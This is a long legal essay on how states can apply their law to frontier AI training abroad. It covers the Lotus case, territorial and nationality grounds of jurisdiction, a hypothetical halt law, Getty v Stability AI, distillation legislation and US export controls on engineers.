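# Extraterritorial jurisdiction over frontier AI projects in international law

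## What jurisdiction means and how an AI project touches several states

Extraterritorial jurisdiction is a state's authority to apply its law to people, property or conduct outside its borders. States routinely prosecute citizens for crimes committed abroad, fine foreign cartels that push up prices at home, and set conditions for the goods they let in. No general treaty governs the practice, as Ryngaert notes in *International jurisdiction law* (2023). The limits come from customary international law, the unwritten rules that states build up through what they do and what they accept as lawful.

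Extraterritorial jurisdiction matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, because developers can move. If a government forbids a training run on its own soil, the company can carry it out in another country. Whether the government's law can still apply to the company there depends a good deal on where the parts of the project are located.

### The parts of a training run

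A training run is a very long computation. A developer, usually a company, designs the model, gathers the data and writes the software. Thousands of specialised chips then process the data for weeks or months, while engineers monitor the run, restart it when hardware fails and decide when to stop. The run produces the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which together with its architecture make up the working model. Customers mostly use the model over the internet.

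Very little of an AI project has to happen in one place. The chips usually sit together in a data centre because they exchange data constantly, and the data centre needs so much electricity that developers look for countries with spare power. But an engineer can start or stop the training run from a laptop on another continent. The firm that designed the chips may come from a country that has neither the factory that made them nor the data centre. The weights are a file, and a copy can cross a border without anyone there noticing. The company can change its country of registration by filing papers, without moving any machines.

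It is hard to measure how often the parts of an AI project are in different countries, but *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence for data centres. It catalogued 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States and recorded who operated each one. US companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value, which the study used as a stand-in for computing power. Among projects with a reported AI use, the US share of investment value was 56%. Operators from the country where the data centre stood accounted for 11% of the value. A foreign government or company played some part in 537 of the 775 projects.

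These numbers are rough, because the team stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024 and found no operator for about half the projects. Still, a government that builds a data centre at home for the sake of independence may well find that a foreign state has a legal claim on the company that runs it. Richardson and colleagues also warn that a legal claim over a data centre does not by itself give a state control of it, which applies to every ground of jurisdiction.

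### Three powers under one name

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers, because different rules govern each. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) sets out the usual definitions, which come from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, issued in 2018. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make its law apply to persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its authority to apply law to persons or things, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel compliance, for example by arrest, seizure or shutdown.

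A parliament prescribes when it forbids its citizens to train certain models anywhere in the world. A court adjudicates when it tries one of those citizens. A police officer who arrests her at the airport is enforcing the law, as is an official who cuts the power to a data centre. A state can prescribe rules for conduct far beyond its borders, but it generally cannot enforce them there unless the other state agrees. Many laws about conduct abroad therefore bind people whom the state cannot act against until they come home.

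Adjudication is the disputed kind of jurisdiction. The Restatement takes the view that customary law places no limit on it, while Ryngaert thinks that it does, or at least could. This dispute matters little for AI training, where the arguments are about what a state may forbid and what it may physically stop.

### The Lotus case

Almost every argument about these powers goes back to the Permanent Court of International Justice's judgment in *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927). On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. The Lotus sailed on to Constantinople, where Turkish police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and the captain of the Boz-Kourt. A criminal court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France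 protested, and the two governments agreed to put the dispute to the Court, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice.

France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction. Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Court took Turkey's side. The twelve judges divided evenly and the President's casting vote decided the case, which is why textbooks report the vote as "seven to six". That figure overstates the division over the collision, because Judge Moore dissented on a different matter, the article of the Turkish code that let Turkey punish foreigners for harming Turks abroad. He agreed that France was not the only state that could try a French officer for the collision, and he counted a majority of seven to five on that question.

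The holding is fairly narrow. The negligence happened on the French ship and the deaths on the Turkish one. The Court treated a ship on the high seas like the territory of the state whose flag it flies. It also called the act and its effects "legally, entirely inseparable", because without the deaths there would be no manslaughter. Each country could therefore prosecute the whole incident.

On the way to that result, the Permanent Court of International Justice made a troublesome remark, that international law does not generally bar states from extending their laws and courts to acts abroad. It said states have "a wide measure of discretion", limited only by certain prohibitive rules. Lawyers usually shorten this to the proposition that states may do whatever the law does not forbid. Judge Loder, in dissent, described it as a world in which "every door is open unless it is closed", and thought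 this contrary to the spirit of international law. But in the same passage the Court held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Turkey had not done so, since it arrested Demons in a Turkish port.

Serdy (2026) defends the judgment by separating the remark from the holding. He argues that one can accept that both flag states may prosecute when an element of the offence occurs on each ship without believing that everything not forbidden is allowed. Conventions of 1952, 1958 and 1982 have since reversed the outcome for collisions, leaving prosecution to the flag state of the accused's ship or to the accused's own state. The reasoning has lasted better, as when an arbitral tribunal found in 2020 that India shared jurisdiction with Italy over Italian marines on an Italian ship who had shot two Indian fishermen, because the shooting was not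 an incident "of navigation" and so fell outside the treaty rule.

### From freedom to a genuine connection

Ryngaert finds in a handbook chapter that state practice has followed a different model, drawn up by a Harvard research project in 1935, under which a state may regulate conduct abroad only if it can name an accepted ground for doing so. Resar (2025), in *Self-Protection in World Society*, likewise finds that practice has settled on such permissive grounds. Governments had clear reason to prefer this model. If silence in the law counted as permission, anyone could fall under the criminal law of every state at once, including states they had never visited and whose laws they had no way of knowing. The jurist J. L. Brierly called that prospect intolerable within a year of the judgment.

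Ryngaert and Resar count five grounds, because they treat effects as a form of territory. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists effects separately and arrives at six:

- Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that happens, wholly or in part, on its own soil.
- Under the effects principle, it may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home, such as a foreign cartel that distorts its markets.
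- Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act.
- Passive personality lets it punish acts abroad that harm its nationals, a ground that states widely accept for terrorism and less clearly for anything else.
- The protective principle covers conduct abroad by foreigners that is directed against the state's security or a few other fundamental interests, with espionage and counterfeiting as the classic examples.
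- Universal jurisdiction covers a few grave offences, among them piracy, genocide and torture, with no link to the state that prosecutes.

Section 407 of the Restatement (Fourth) sets a more general test, under which customary law lets a state prescribe only if it has a genuine connection to the person, thing or act concerned. The six grounds are the usual ways of showing that connection, except for universal jurisdiction, which rests on the shared concern of all states about the offence. Resar admits that the exact relation between the test and the grounds is unsettled. A state might conceivably show a genuine connection that fits none of them.

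Ryngaert sees something useful in that openness, since new kinds of connection can win acceptance as practice changes. He also thinks the drafters failed to address the hard question of which territorial links are genuine. They wrote as if all of them were, though some are very thin. His example is a dollar payment between two foreigners that passes briefly through an American bank account. The Restatement gives no way to tell whether this is a genuine connection with the United States. Section 407 also gives little guidance on the AI equivalents, such as a backup copy of the weights on a server in a third country.

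A Restatement is evidence of the law, but it binds nobody. American lawyers write it partly with American courts in mind, and it carries weight abroad to the extent that foreign lawyers find it accurate. They mostly seem to find section 407 accurate.

### No rule for who goes first

Several states can have a genuine connection to the same project. Customary law has no rule of priority between their competing claims, as the Transnational Litigation Blog states, and Ryngaert agrees that even territory has no formal precedence over the other grounds for jurisdiction. In criminal cases, the state where the conduct occurs often does go first, for the practical reason that the suspect tends to be there.

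In the 1970s some US courts, worried about how far American competition law was reaching into other countries, began to weigh American interests against those of the foreign state before applying it. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, published in 1987, tried to make this practice a duty. Under its section 403, a state with a valid ground for jurisdiction still could not use it where doing so would be unreasonable, which was judged by balancing the interests involved. The *Restatement* presented this rule as international law, binding on every state.

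The Restatement (Fourth) dropped the duty to balance interests case by case, concluding that states do not practise such balancing as a legal obligation. It kept a principle for interpreting American statutes, under which a US court may read a law more narrowly out of respect for other countries. Even Ryngaert, who would have liked section 403 to succeed, concedes that it never became custom. He found two decisions that supported it as custom, a German one from 1982 and an American one from 2004. The Court of Justice of the European Union had refused to take that approach in a 1988 cartel case about wood pulp.

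He disagrees about what follows, and would still derive a duty of reasonableness from broader principles of international law, such as non-intervention, proportionality and the ban on abusing a right. He points out that if reasonableness is a matter of American law only, an American court can find it reasonable to interfere with another country's authority because the interference serves a legitimate American interest, even where the foreign interest is weightier. That criticism seems fair, though it bears more on what the law ought to be than on what a government could now prove before a tribunal.

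### Krisch's objection to the territorial picture

*Jurisdiction Unbound* (Krisch, 2022) argues that, in regulating global business, states no longer keep to mostly separate spheres of jurisdiction, as the account above assumes. They still invoke territory and nationality, but they interpret both so broadly that very weak connections suffice and the old categories no longer limit them.

He builds the case from five areas of practice: football corruption, shipping emissions, banks, supply chains and search engines. In the corruption scandal at FIFA, world football's governing body, the defendants were mostly from Latin America and the Caribbean and had made their deals in Switzerland and elsewhere. American prosecutors charged them on the basis of payments through US banks and trips through New York airports. Neither Switzerland nor the other countries seem to have objected, and many of the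 defendants were extradited to the United States. In shipping, the European Union requires ships that call at its ports to report carbon emissions from parts of the voyage far outside its waters.

In Krisch's account, the result is many overlapping claims with no hierarchy among them, and a state's reach depends in practice on whether it can control the company. A few large economies can do this by threatening to shut a firm out of a market it needs, so they end up setting rules for everyone. Krisch describes the outcome as often oligarchical.

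Roger O'Keefe replied in *Cooperative national regulation to secure transnational public goods* (2022) that the same law of jurisdiction also helps states cooperate, since many treaties require their members to exercise jurisdiction over a shared problem. Krisch answered that they disagree less about the law than about its consequences. In Krisch's view, wide jurisdiction need not lead to domination, but is likely to when economic inequality is as stark as it is today.

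Krisch chose areas where the pressure on the old rules was strong, and he does not claim they are typical. He also reports that American sanctions against foreigners who trade with a third country remain highly contested, and that an EU scheme to charge airlines for emissions outside European airspace met so much resistance that the rules were suspended. The more important limit for AI is that the targets in his examples usually wanted something the regulating state controlled, such as access to a port, a dollar account or customers. A state has very little leverage over a developer that wants nothing from it.

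### The example project

An invented case illustrates what each ground of jurisdiction can do. An AI company started in State A and later moved its incorporation to State B. It trains its next model in a data centre in State C, on 20,000 chips designed by a firm in State A. Of its 300 staff, 120 are nationals of State A, and 30 of those still work from State A, where they can start or stop the training run. The company will sell the finished model in State D. State E's only link to the project is that an accident with the model could harm people there.

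State A then passes a halt law, which is a law or order that forbids or suspends AI training above a stated level, and the run in State C exceeds that level. Here State A is the home state, meaning the state that the developer comes from and that wants to regulate the developer's training abroad. State C is the host state, where the training takes place.

| State | Link to the project | Grounds it could try |
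|---|---|---|
| A | Origin of the company and of the chip design; 120 nationals on the staff, 30 of them on its soil | Territory, nationality, effects, and control over the chips as exported goods |
| B | Place of incorporation | Nationality of the company |
| C | Data centre | Territory |
| D | Future customers | Territory, through conditions on what may be sold there |
| E | Exposure to an accident | Effects, the protective principle, universal jurisdiction |

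State A's position is somewhat like the reverse of the Lotus case, in which the act happened on foreign "territory" and the harm at home. The 30 people working in State A give commands that take effect in State C. Whether this makes the training partly an act on State A's territory is debatable, as is nearly every other entry in the right-hand column.

If one of State A's grounds does hold, however, its halt law validly forbids a run that State C allows and may even have tried to attract with cheap electricity. Neither state has exceeded its jurisdiction to prescribe, and no rule of customary international law gives priority to either the prohibition or the permission. The two states have very unequal power to enforce. State C can shut the data centre tomorrow. State A can arrest the 30 people who work on its territory, but it cannot send even an inspector to State C without State C's consent.

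State E is in a weaker position than any of the others. It has no one to arrest and nothing to withhold. Three grounds for jurisdiction are open to it, but Krisch found hardly any trace of two of them, the protective principle and universal jurisdiction, in the practice he surveyed.

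## Territorial jurisdiction when foreign training is directed from home soil

State A can arrest the 30 employees who work on its soil. It can convict them only if its halt law covers their work and international law allows it to apply the law that way. The most direct argument for jurisdiction is territorial. The chips run in State C, but part of the training arguably takes place in State A, because people there direct it.

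### One element on home soil

The territorial principle takes two forms. Subjective territoriality lets a state apply its law to conduct that begins on its soil and finishes abroad, and objective territoriality covers conduct that begins abroad and finishes on its soil. If a man fires a rifle across a border and kills someone, the country he fired from can rely on the subjective form and the country where the victim died can rely on the objective form. Turkey's claim in the Lotus case was based on objective territoriality.

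*Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a report by European and Chinese lawyers, calls the basis for both forms the "constituent elements" approach. A constituent element is something a prosecutor has to prove to establish the offence, such as the shot or the death. If one element occurs at home, the state may prosecute the whole offence, including the parts that happened abroad.

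A state cannot base territorial jurisdiction on an act that is not an element of the offence, however much the offence depended on it. Buying the rifle used in a shooting, for example, is usually only preparation. If no element of a foreign offence occurred on a state's territory and only its wider consequences reached there, the state has to rely on the effects principle, which is more contested outside economic law.

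### The same rule over a network

Lawyers have applied this rule to computer networks with little change. Van Benthem and colleagues argue that the customary rules apply to networks automatically, without the need for new state practice specific to computers. A hacker who breaks into a foreign machine from his home country begins the offence there. The country where the machine is damaged can treat the interference with the machine's data as a result on its own soil.

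They do see states putting more weight on objective territoriality online. A company can choose where to process data, and so choose the law that suits it best. Cloud services may also split the processing among several countries, which makes it hard to say where any of it happened. The results are easier to locate, and a country that only hosts a server may have little interest in what passes through it.

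This trend does not help State A, because a training run in State C has no result in State A until somebody copies the weights or uses the model there. State A therefore has to argue that the conduct began on its own territory. But the objections to subjective territoriality are weaker here than in an ordinary data-processing case. The 20,000 chips sit in one data centre, which is hard to hide. More importantly, State A's argument depends on where the engineer is, and an engineer can be in only one country at a time.

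### What the 30 employees do

Whether an employee commits an element of the offence depends on how State A defines the offence. A narrow halt law might forbid anyone "to carry out" training above the stated level, while a broad one might forbid anyone "to carry out, direct, finance or knowingly assist" it.

| Act in State A | Under the narrow law | Under the broad law |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the training code | Preparation | An element, if the employee knows what the code is for |
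| Launching the run | Probably an element | An element |
| Adjusting the run | Probably an element | An element |
| Approving the spending | Preparation or assistance | An element |
| Holding credentials that can stop the run | Neither | An element only if the law adds a duty to stop it |

Launching the run is the clearest case of directing foreign training from home soil. An engineer types a command in State A, and chips in State C start work almost at once, much as a shot fired in one state can land across the border. A defence that the training happens entirely in State C, where the chips change the weights, seems weak because chips cannot commit offences and the technicians there may not know what their machines are computing.

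Adjusting the run from home soil is nearly as strong a territorial link as launching it there. Over several weeks, engineers restart the run, change the mix of data, or lower the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of data alters the weights. States claim territorial jurisdiction over conduct that continues on their soil as well as conduct that starts there. A company could fly one person to State C to launch the run, but moving weeks of supervision there would be harder.

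Code is different because engineers may write it months before a training run, and the same code can serve both a small lawful run and a large forbidden one. The answer changes if State A forbids "developing" a model, which plausibly covers design as well as training. State A would then need a knowledge requirement, or its law would also apply to programmers who write general-purpose software.

A finance director who approves the invoices for a training run is not liable under the narrow law, because paying for a run is not carrying it out. Under the broad law, she commits an element of the offence at home. Her link to the offence is arguably stronger than that of the payments through US banks in the FIFA case, since she decides whether the run goes ahead.

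An employee in State A who merely holds credentials for the training run is not training the model. But State A could order anyone on its soil who can stop the run to do so. The offence would then be a failure to act, which arguably happens where the employee is, so the forbidden conduct would be entirely in State A. State C might still object that State A was remotely shutting down State C's data centre.

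One element of the conduct on a state's territory may satisfy the formal rule, but a genuine connection presumably requires more than a trivial act there. Thirty people who run the training from that territory every day appear to provide a solid link, unlike a single accountant. The company can break that link fairly easily by moving the 30 people abroad or cancelling their access. US courts ask a related question about US statutes when they identify the conduct that is a statute's "focus".

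### Getty Images v Stability AI

A copyright dispute in London shows how hard it can be to prove where training took place. In January 2023, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the English company Stability AI. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its pictures while training the image generator Stable Diffusion. UK copyright is territorial, so Getty had to show that the copying happened in the UK.

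Getty had little direct evidence that Stability had trained its model in the UK. Freshfields' *High Court refuses Stability AI's application for summary judgment* explains that Getty inferred the place of training from the location of Stability's employees. Stability replied that it had used a cluster of chips in the United States, rented from Amazon's cloud business, and that nobody in the UK had worked on the model. It asked the court to reject the claim without a trial.

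In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2023), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court refused to dismiss Getty's training claim before trial. She accepted that some of the evidence "would (on its face) provide strong support" for Stability's account that the training took place outside the UK, as The Global Legal Post's *High Court allows Getty Images' IP dispute with Stability AI* reported. But the evidence had gaps. Stability's chief executive had ruled out some employees by job title alone, and he had told interviewers about bringing Ukrainian developers to the UK. Amazon's billing records showed data transfers involving its London region, which Stability's witness had not yet identified. Getty's expert also said that someone could have trained the open-source version on a desktop computer.

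Getty dropped the training claim shortly before closing submissions in June 2025, accepting that it had no evidence of training in the UK. The High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), handed down on 4 November, therefore contains no finding on where the training took place, and Stability had not asked for one. In December, the judge ruled on the final order in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She dismissed the training claim but insisted that the order record that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided it.

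Getty Images v Stability AI is not authority for the view that training happens only where the chips are. The court also did not decide whether an engineer in London who directs an American cluster is training a model in the UK, because Stability's defence was that no such engineer existed. As Getty pleaded its case, the location of staff mattered mainly as evidence of where the copies were.

State A would have an easier time than Getty in some ways, because frontier models are not trained on desktop computers and State A can question the 30 employees and seize their laptops. It would still need to show who gave which commands, and from where, and the company's logs may be in State B or State C. A prosecutor would also have to meet a higher standard of proof than Getty did.

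Getty maintained a second claim that did not depend on training in the UK. Under section 27(3) of the UK's copyright act, an imported article is an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the judge held that an AI model can be an "article" even though it is intangible, but that it cannot be an infringing copy if it has never stored copies of the works. Getty argues that this ruling gives too little weight to the words of section 27(3), according to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects*. It took the point to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The appeal does not reconsider where the training happened, but if Getty wins, the location will matter less, because a developer could infringe by importing a model that it trained lawfully abroad.

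### Should UK rules follow training overseas?

In its consultation on copyright and AI, the British government said it wanted developers operating in the UK to comply with UK law on training even if they train elsewhere. The House of Lords went further. Bristows' *Training AI models and extraterritorial application of copyright rules* describes the Lords' proposed clause, which would have applied UK copyright law to general-purpose models "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying took place.

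The main argument for such a rule is fairness between competitors. A developer that trains in the UK and pays for licences is at a disadvantage against one that trains abroad, pays nothing and sells to the same customers. Bristows accepts that rationale for a similar recital in the EU's AI Act, though it doubts that copyright law can apply to copying in another country.

Shemtov (2026), in *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, argues that the UK should resist using market access to export copyright standards. He thinks the approach fits poorly with public international law and the territorial character of copyright, and that its legal basis is uncertain. He also expects it to discourage investment and limit British access to advanced models.

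Shemtov's legal objection is strongest against a rule like the Lords' clause, which treats copying abroad as if it were subject to UK copyright. It is much weaker against State A's claim over the 30 employees, because State A would be regulating what people do on its own soil. The fairness argument is stronger for a halt law than for copyright. A photographer who cannot sue over foreign training loses a licence fee, but a halt law may achieve nothing if it only moves a dangerous run abroad. Shemtov's practical worry also applies to a halt law, because a state that pursues companies for directing foreign training from its soil gives them a reason to move their engineers as well as their chips.

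### Distillation and contact with home servers

Activity directed from abroad can also have a territorial link to State A. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers. A foreign lab with no staff in State A might get those answers from servers there.

American officials say Chinese labs do this on a large scale. In July 2026 a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China wrote in a joint report that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers.

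As introduced on 15 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' bill H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to build or improve another model. The extraction must involve querying that gets round access controls, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms of service that specifically forbid training on the model's answers. Officials may infer the purpose from signs such as the volume of queries or the coordinated use of many accounts.

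The State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would publish a list of them. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The President could also freeze attackers' property in the United States or held by US persons.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April (Congress Docket, 2026). Hansen was still urging the federal government to pass it in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). Zhou found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) that, as of October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

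The bill's definitions require a US owner, wherever the servers are, so as introduced it would cover an American company's model answering questions from a data centre in Ireland. It would cut the foreign lab off from American property and possibly American exports, but it would not forbid the lab to train. The United States can impose these restrictions without claiming that the training took place on its soil.

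A state could probably go further and use contact with its servers as a territorial ground for jurisdiction over the access itself. Each query makes a machine in State A compute an answer, so if the offence is obtaining answers with false credentials, much of it happens there. Breaking the terms of service is a weaker basis. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) criticises the bill for relying so heavily on those terms, and a criminal law that did the same would let a company decide by contract what foreigners may do. The Institute for Law & AI also questions the common assumption that distillation is a form of theft.

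The training is harder for State A to reach. Once the answers are on a disk in State C, the run needs nothing from State A, and under an ordinary halt law, collecting them counts only as preparation. State A could define the offence as training on answers that the lab obtained by fraud from servers in State A. The fraud would then be an element of the offence committed in State A, which would satisfy the formal rule.

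Even so, the connection could be thin, because a cloud company may send a query to whichever data centre has spare capacity. The server's location can then be as accidental as the route of a dollar payment between two foreigners. State A would have a stronger case for jurisdiction over millions of coordinated queries from fake accounts than over a handful that happened to reach its servers. A lab that gathers its own data has no contact with those servers, however large and dangerous its training run.

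## Nationality jurisdiction over engineers who work abroad

The company can weaken State A's territorial claim by flying its 30 engineers to State C, but they remain nationals of State A wherever they work, as do the 90 colleagues who already live abroad.

The nationality principle bases jurisdiction on citizenship, so a state does not have to show that any of the conduct took place on its territory or that any harm reached it. For individuals, this is the least disputed ground for extraterritorial jurisdiction. Citizens abroad can still return home, ask a consulate for help and often vote, so it seems fair that they still have duties to their state. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens, and without this principle some of them could not try a citizen who committed a murder abroad and then came home. The serious disputes are mostly about companies, especially foreign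 subsidiaries.

### Blackmer's subpoenas

Harry Blackmer was an American oil executive who moved to France in 1924, when prosecutors at home wanted him as a witness in the Teapot Dome corruption scandal. Congress passed a statute in 1926, largely to get him back. The statute let a court send a subpoena to an American consul, who would give it to the witness along with money for travel. If the witness did not appear, the court could seize his property in the United States and fine him up to $100,000. Blackmer ignored two subpoenas, and the court fined him $30,000 for each.

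The U.S. Supreme Court upheld both fines in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). Chief Justice Hughes reasoned that Blackmer still owed allegiance to the United States, so its laws could bind him in Paris. Hughes saw "no question of international law" in the case, only a question about a citizen's duties to his own government. He also held that merely notifying an American in France of those duties did not violate any right of France.

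The remark about international law is slightly overstated, since the opinion cites a treatise for the rule that the law of nations permits such jurisdiction. The opinion is also one country's court ruling on that country's statute, so other states could treat it as no more than evidence of practice, though few governments would dispute the result.

Blackmer's lawyers objected that the statute could only hurt people who owned property in the United States. The Court answered that he was liable because he had disobeyed, regardless of what he owned. That settles the constitutional point, but the lawyers were right about the statute's practical reach. An engineer with a house or shares in State A is in much the same position as Blackmer, while one with no property there can ignore the halt law until she wants to go home.

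### Residents

The 1926 statute also covered people merely "domiciled" in the United States. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials, also applies to "domestic concerns", which include residents as well as citizens. Transnational Litigation Blog cites the act as an example of nationality jurisdiction, which it treats as covering a state's residents as well as its nationals.

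The act treats nationals and residents slightly differently. Since 1998 it has covered bribes that US nationals pay entirely abroad, even without use of the mails or any other channel of American commerce. For a resident who is not a national, prosecutors still need to show such use. Congress seems to have been more cautious about residents, and State A would have reason to be cautious too.

### How the US-person controls work

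Section 744.6 of the US Export Administration Regulations regulates what people do, whereas most export controls apply to goods, so it can cover work that involves no American product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, identifies the legal basis in *Expansion of Certain End Use and End User Controls* (2021) as a 2018 statute. That statute directs the President to control what "US persons" do in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, foreign military intelligence and a few related activities.

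A US person is a citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee with protected status, wherever that person lives. The term also covers companies organised under US law and anyone physically in the United States, including visitors.

The US regulation *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (eCFR, as of 13 August 2026) prohibits US persons from giving "support" to the listed weapons work, or to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, without a licence. Support includes shipping goods from one foreign country to another, moving them within a country, or helping someone else to do either. It also includes "performing any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist the forbidden end use, so an ordinary salaried job can be an offence.

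Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains that "knowledge" in these regulations includes an awareness that something is highly probable, so the rule can apply to an engineer who is not certain that her employer works for an intelligence service. Because the rule says "may assist", she also does not have to know that her own work will help.

### American staff at Chinese chip makers

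This section lets BIS inform US persons that an activity needs a licence because it "could involve" support for weapons programmes. In October 2022 BIS used it against China's chip industry, requiring US persons to get licences for a whole class of commercial work on making advanced chips there.

Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The Financial Times reported that Yangtze Memory, a Chinese maker of memory chips, had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who all had to find out whether they could keep their jobs. Some of this reaction was probably caution about an unclear rule, since the restrictions covered supplying and servicing equipment and did not ban Americans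 from every job at a Chinese chip maker.

BIS narrowed the rule a year later. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the aim was to focus the restrictions on people and avoid unintended effects. In the August 2026 text, the chip restrictions apply to Americans who authorise or carry out deliveries of the listed items, or who service the equipment. Clerical staff are exempt, as are individuals who work for companies based in the United States or in a list of friendly countries, unless the company has a Chinese majority owner. An American at ASML therefore no longer needs a licence under this section to service a machine in China. An American employed by a Chinese company generally does need one, and BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse.

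These restrictions were still in force in August 2026, and the latest amendment to the section dated from January 2025.

### The May 2025 statement on AI training

BIS extended the same reasoning to AI in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025). A US person may need a licence to provide any support or do any work that they know may help train AI models for companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. This is the closest current law comes to a rule against working on foreign training runs.

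The licence requirement applies only when the engineer has knowledge that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. An American who helps a Chinese company train a shopping assistant falls outside it. The requirement is harder to apply to an American who helps train a general-purpose frontier model, because such a model could serve civilian or military purposes and the engineer may not know who the customers will be.

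The statement is also not a regulation, but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) points out that such guidance can still give exporters the "knowledge" that triggers a licence requirement. Once BIS has warned people that training for Chinese companies may help the Chinese military, they will find it harder to plead ignorance.

BIS had not written the statement into section 744.6 by August 2026. In November it instead issued an interim rule on chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement applies even without a military purpose, but it controls exports and transfers of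 hardware and does not prohibit engineers from taking jobs.

The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would bar US persons from taking part in certain transactions with foreign developers of prohibited technologies. The proposed rule is open for comment until 7 December.

### A nationality clause for State A

Suppose State A adds a clause to its halt law that prohibits its nationals and permanent residents from carrying out, directing or knowingly assisting a training run above the stated level anywhere in the world. The clause extends the law to the 90 nationals who work abroad, in addition to the 30 whom State A can already reach through territorial jurisdiction.

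Knowledge would be easier to prove than under the American rule, which requires a prosecutor to show what the engineer knew about the model's eventual use. State A would only have to show that she knew roughly how large the run was, and anyone who helps manage 20,000 chips for three months knows that. Someone who cleans data for several projects might not know the run's size. State A could also exempt clerical and support staff, as BIS does.

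State A cannot arrest anyone in State C, but it could seize the engineers' property at home, as the United States did with Blackmer. It could also arrest engineers who return and perhaps impose prison terms like those in some US halt bills. Or it could stop engineers from leaving, as China reportedly did with the founders of the AI company Manus.

Some of the 90 will be dual nationals. Under a 1930 convention that most lawyers take to reflect custom on this point, each state may treat a person with two nationalities as its own, so a second nationality is no defence. It does help in practice, because if the engineer is also a citizen of State C, State C may well refuse to extradite her. Her connection to State A can also be weak, for example if she was born there and left as a baby. The formal rule still seems to be satisfied, but a prosecution would look harsh, and State A could reasonably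 limit the clause to people who have lived there as adults.

**Permanent residents** who have left the country are a harder case. If a citizen of State C holds a residence permit for State A but has gone home to work in the data centre, State A would be regulating a foreigner's conduct in her own country based on a permit she can give up. The US-person definition does cover people like her, but this is about the limit of what the nationality principle can plausibly justify.

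**Renunciation** ends State A's nationality jurisdiction over an engineer's future conduct but not her past conduct. The Harvard draft of 1935 allowed jurisdiction over anyone who was a national at the time of the offence, so an engineer who gives up her citizenship in June can still face trial for a training run she launched in May. State A might try to bind former nationals for a few years afterwards, but there is little precedent for that outside tax law, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights prohibits arbitrarily denying anyone the right to change nationality. Some people do change nationality. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen when the 2022 rule came in, and the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. It is not publicly known whether the rule was his reason. Renunciation would be hard for most engineers, since they need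 another nationality first and may find it difficult to live in State A again.

The clause does not cover the foreigners on the team. There are already 180 of them, and a foreigner can replace any national who resigns.

### Notice and conflicting duties

Citizens have to keep up with the law of a country they may have left decades ago. Under *Blackmer*, a citizen is "personally bound to take notice of the laws" that apply to him. This is reasonable for a duty to testify, especially when a consul delivers the summons by hand, but less reasonable for a technical threshold that officials may revise every year or a policy statement on an agency's website.

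State A can fix most of this easily by notifying all 90 people individually. Section 744.6 already provides for individual notices, with written confirmation within two working days if an official gives the notice orally, although people who receive no notice still have to obey the general prohibitions. State A could go further and make the offence apply only to people who have received a notice. It could also give people time to resign, which would address the complaint that they took their jobs when the work was legal.

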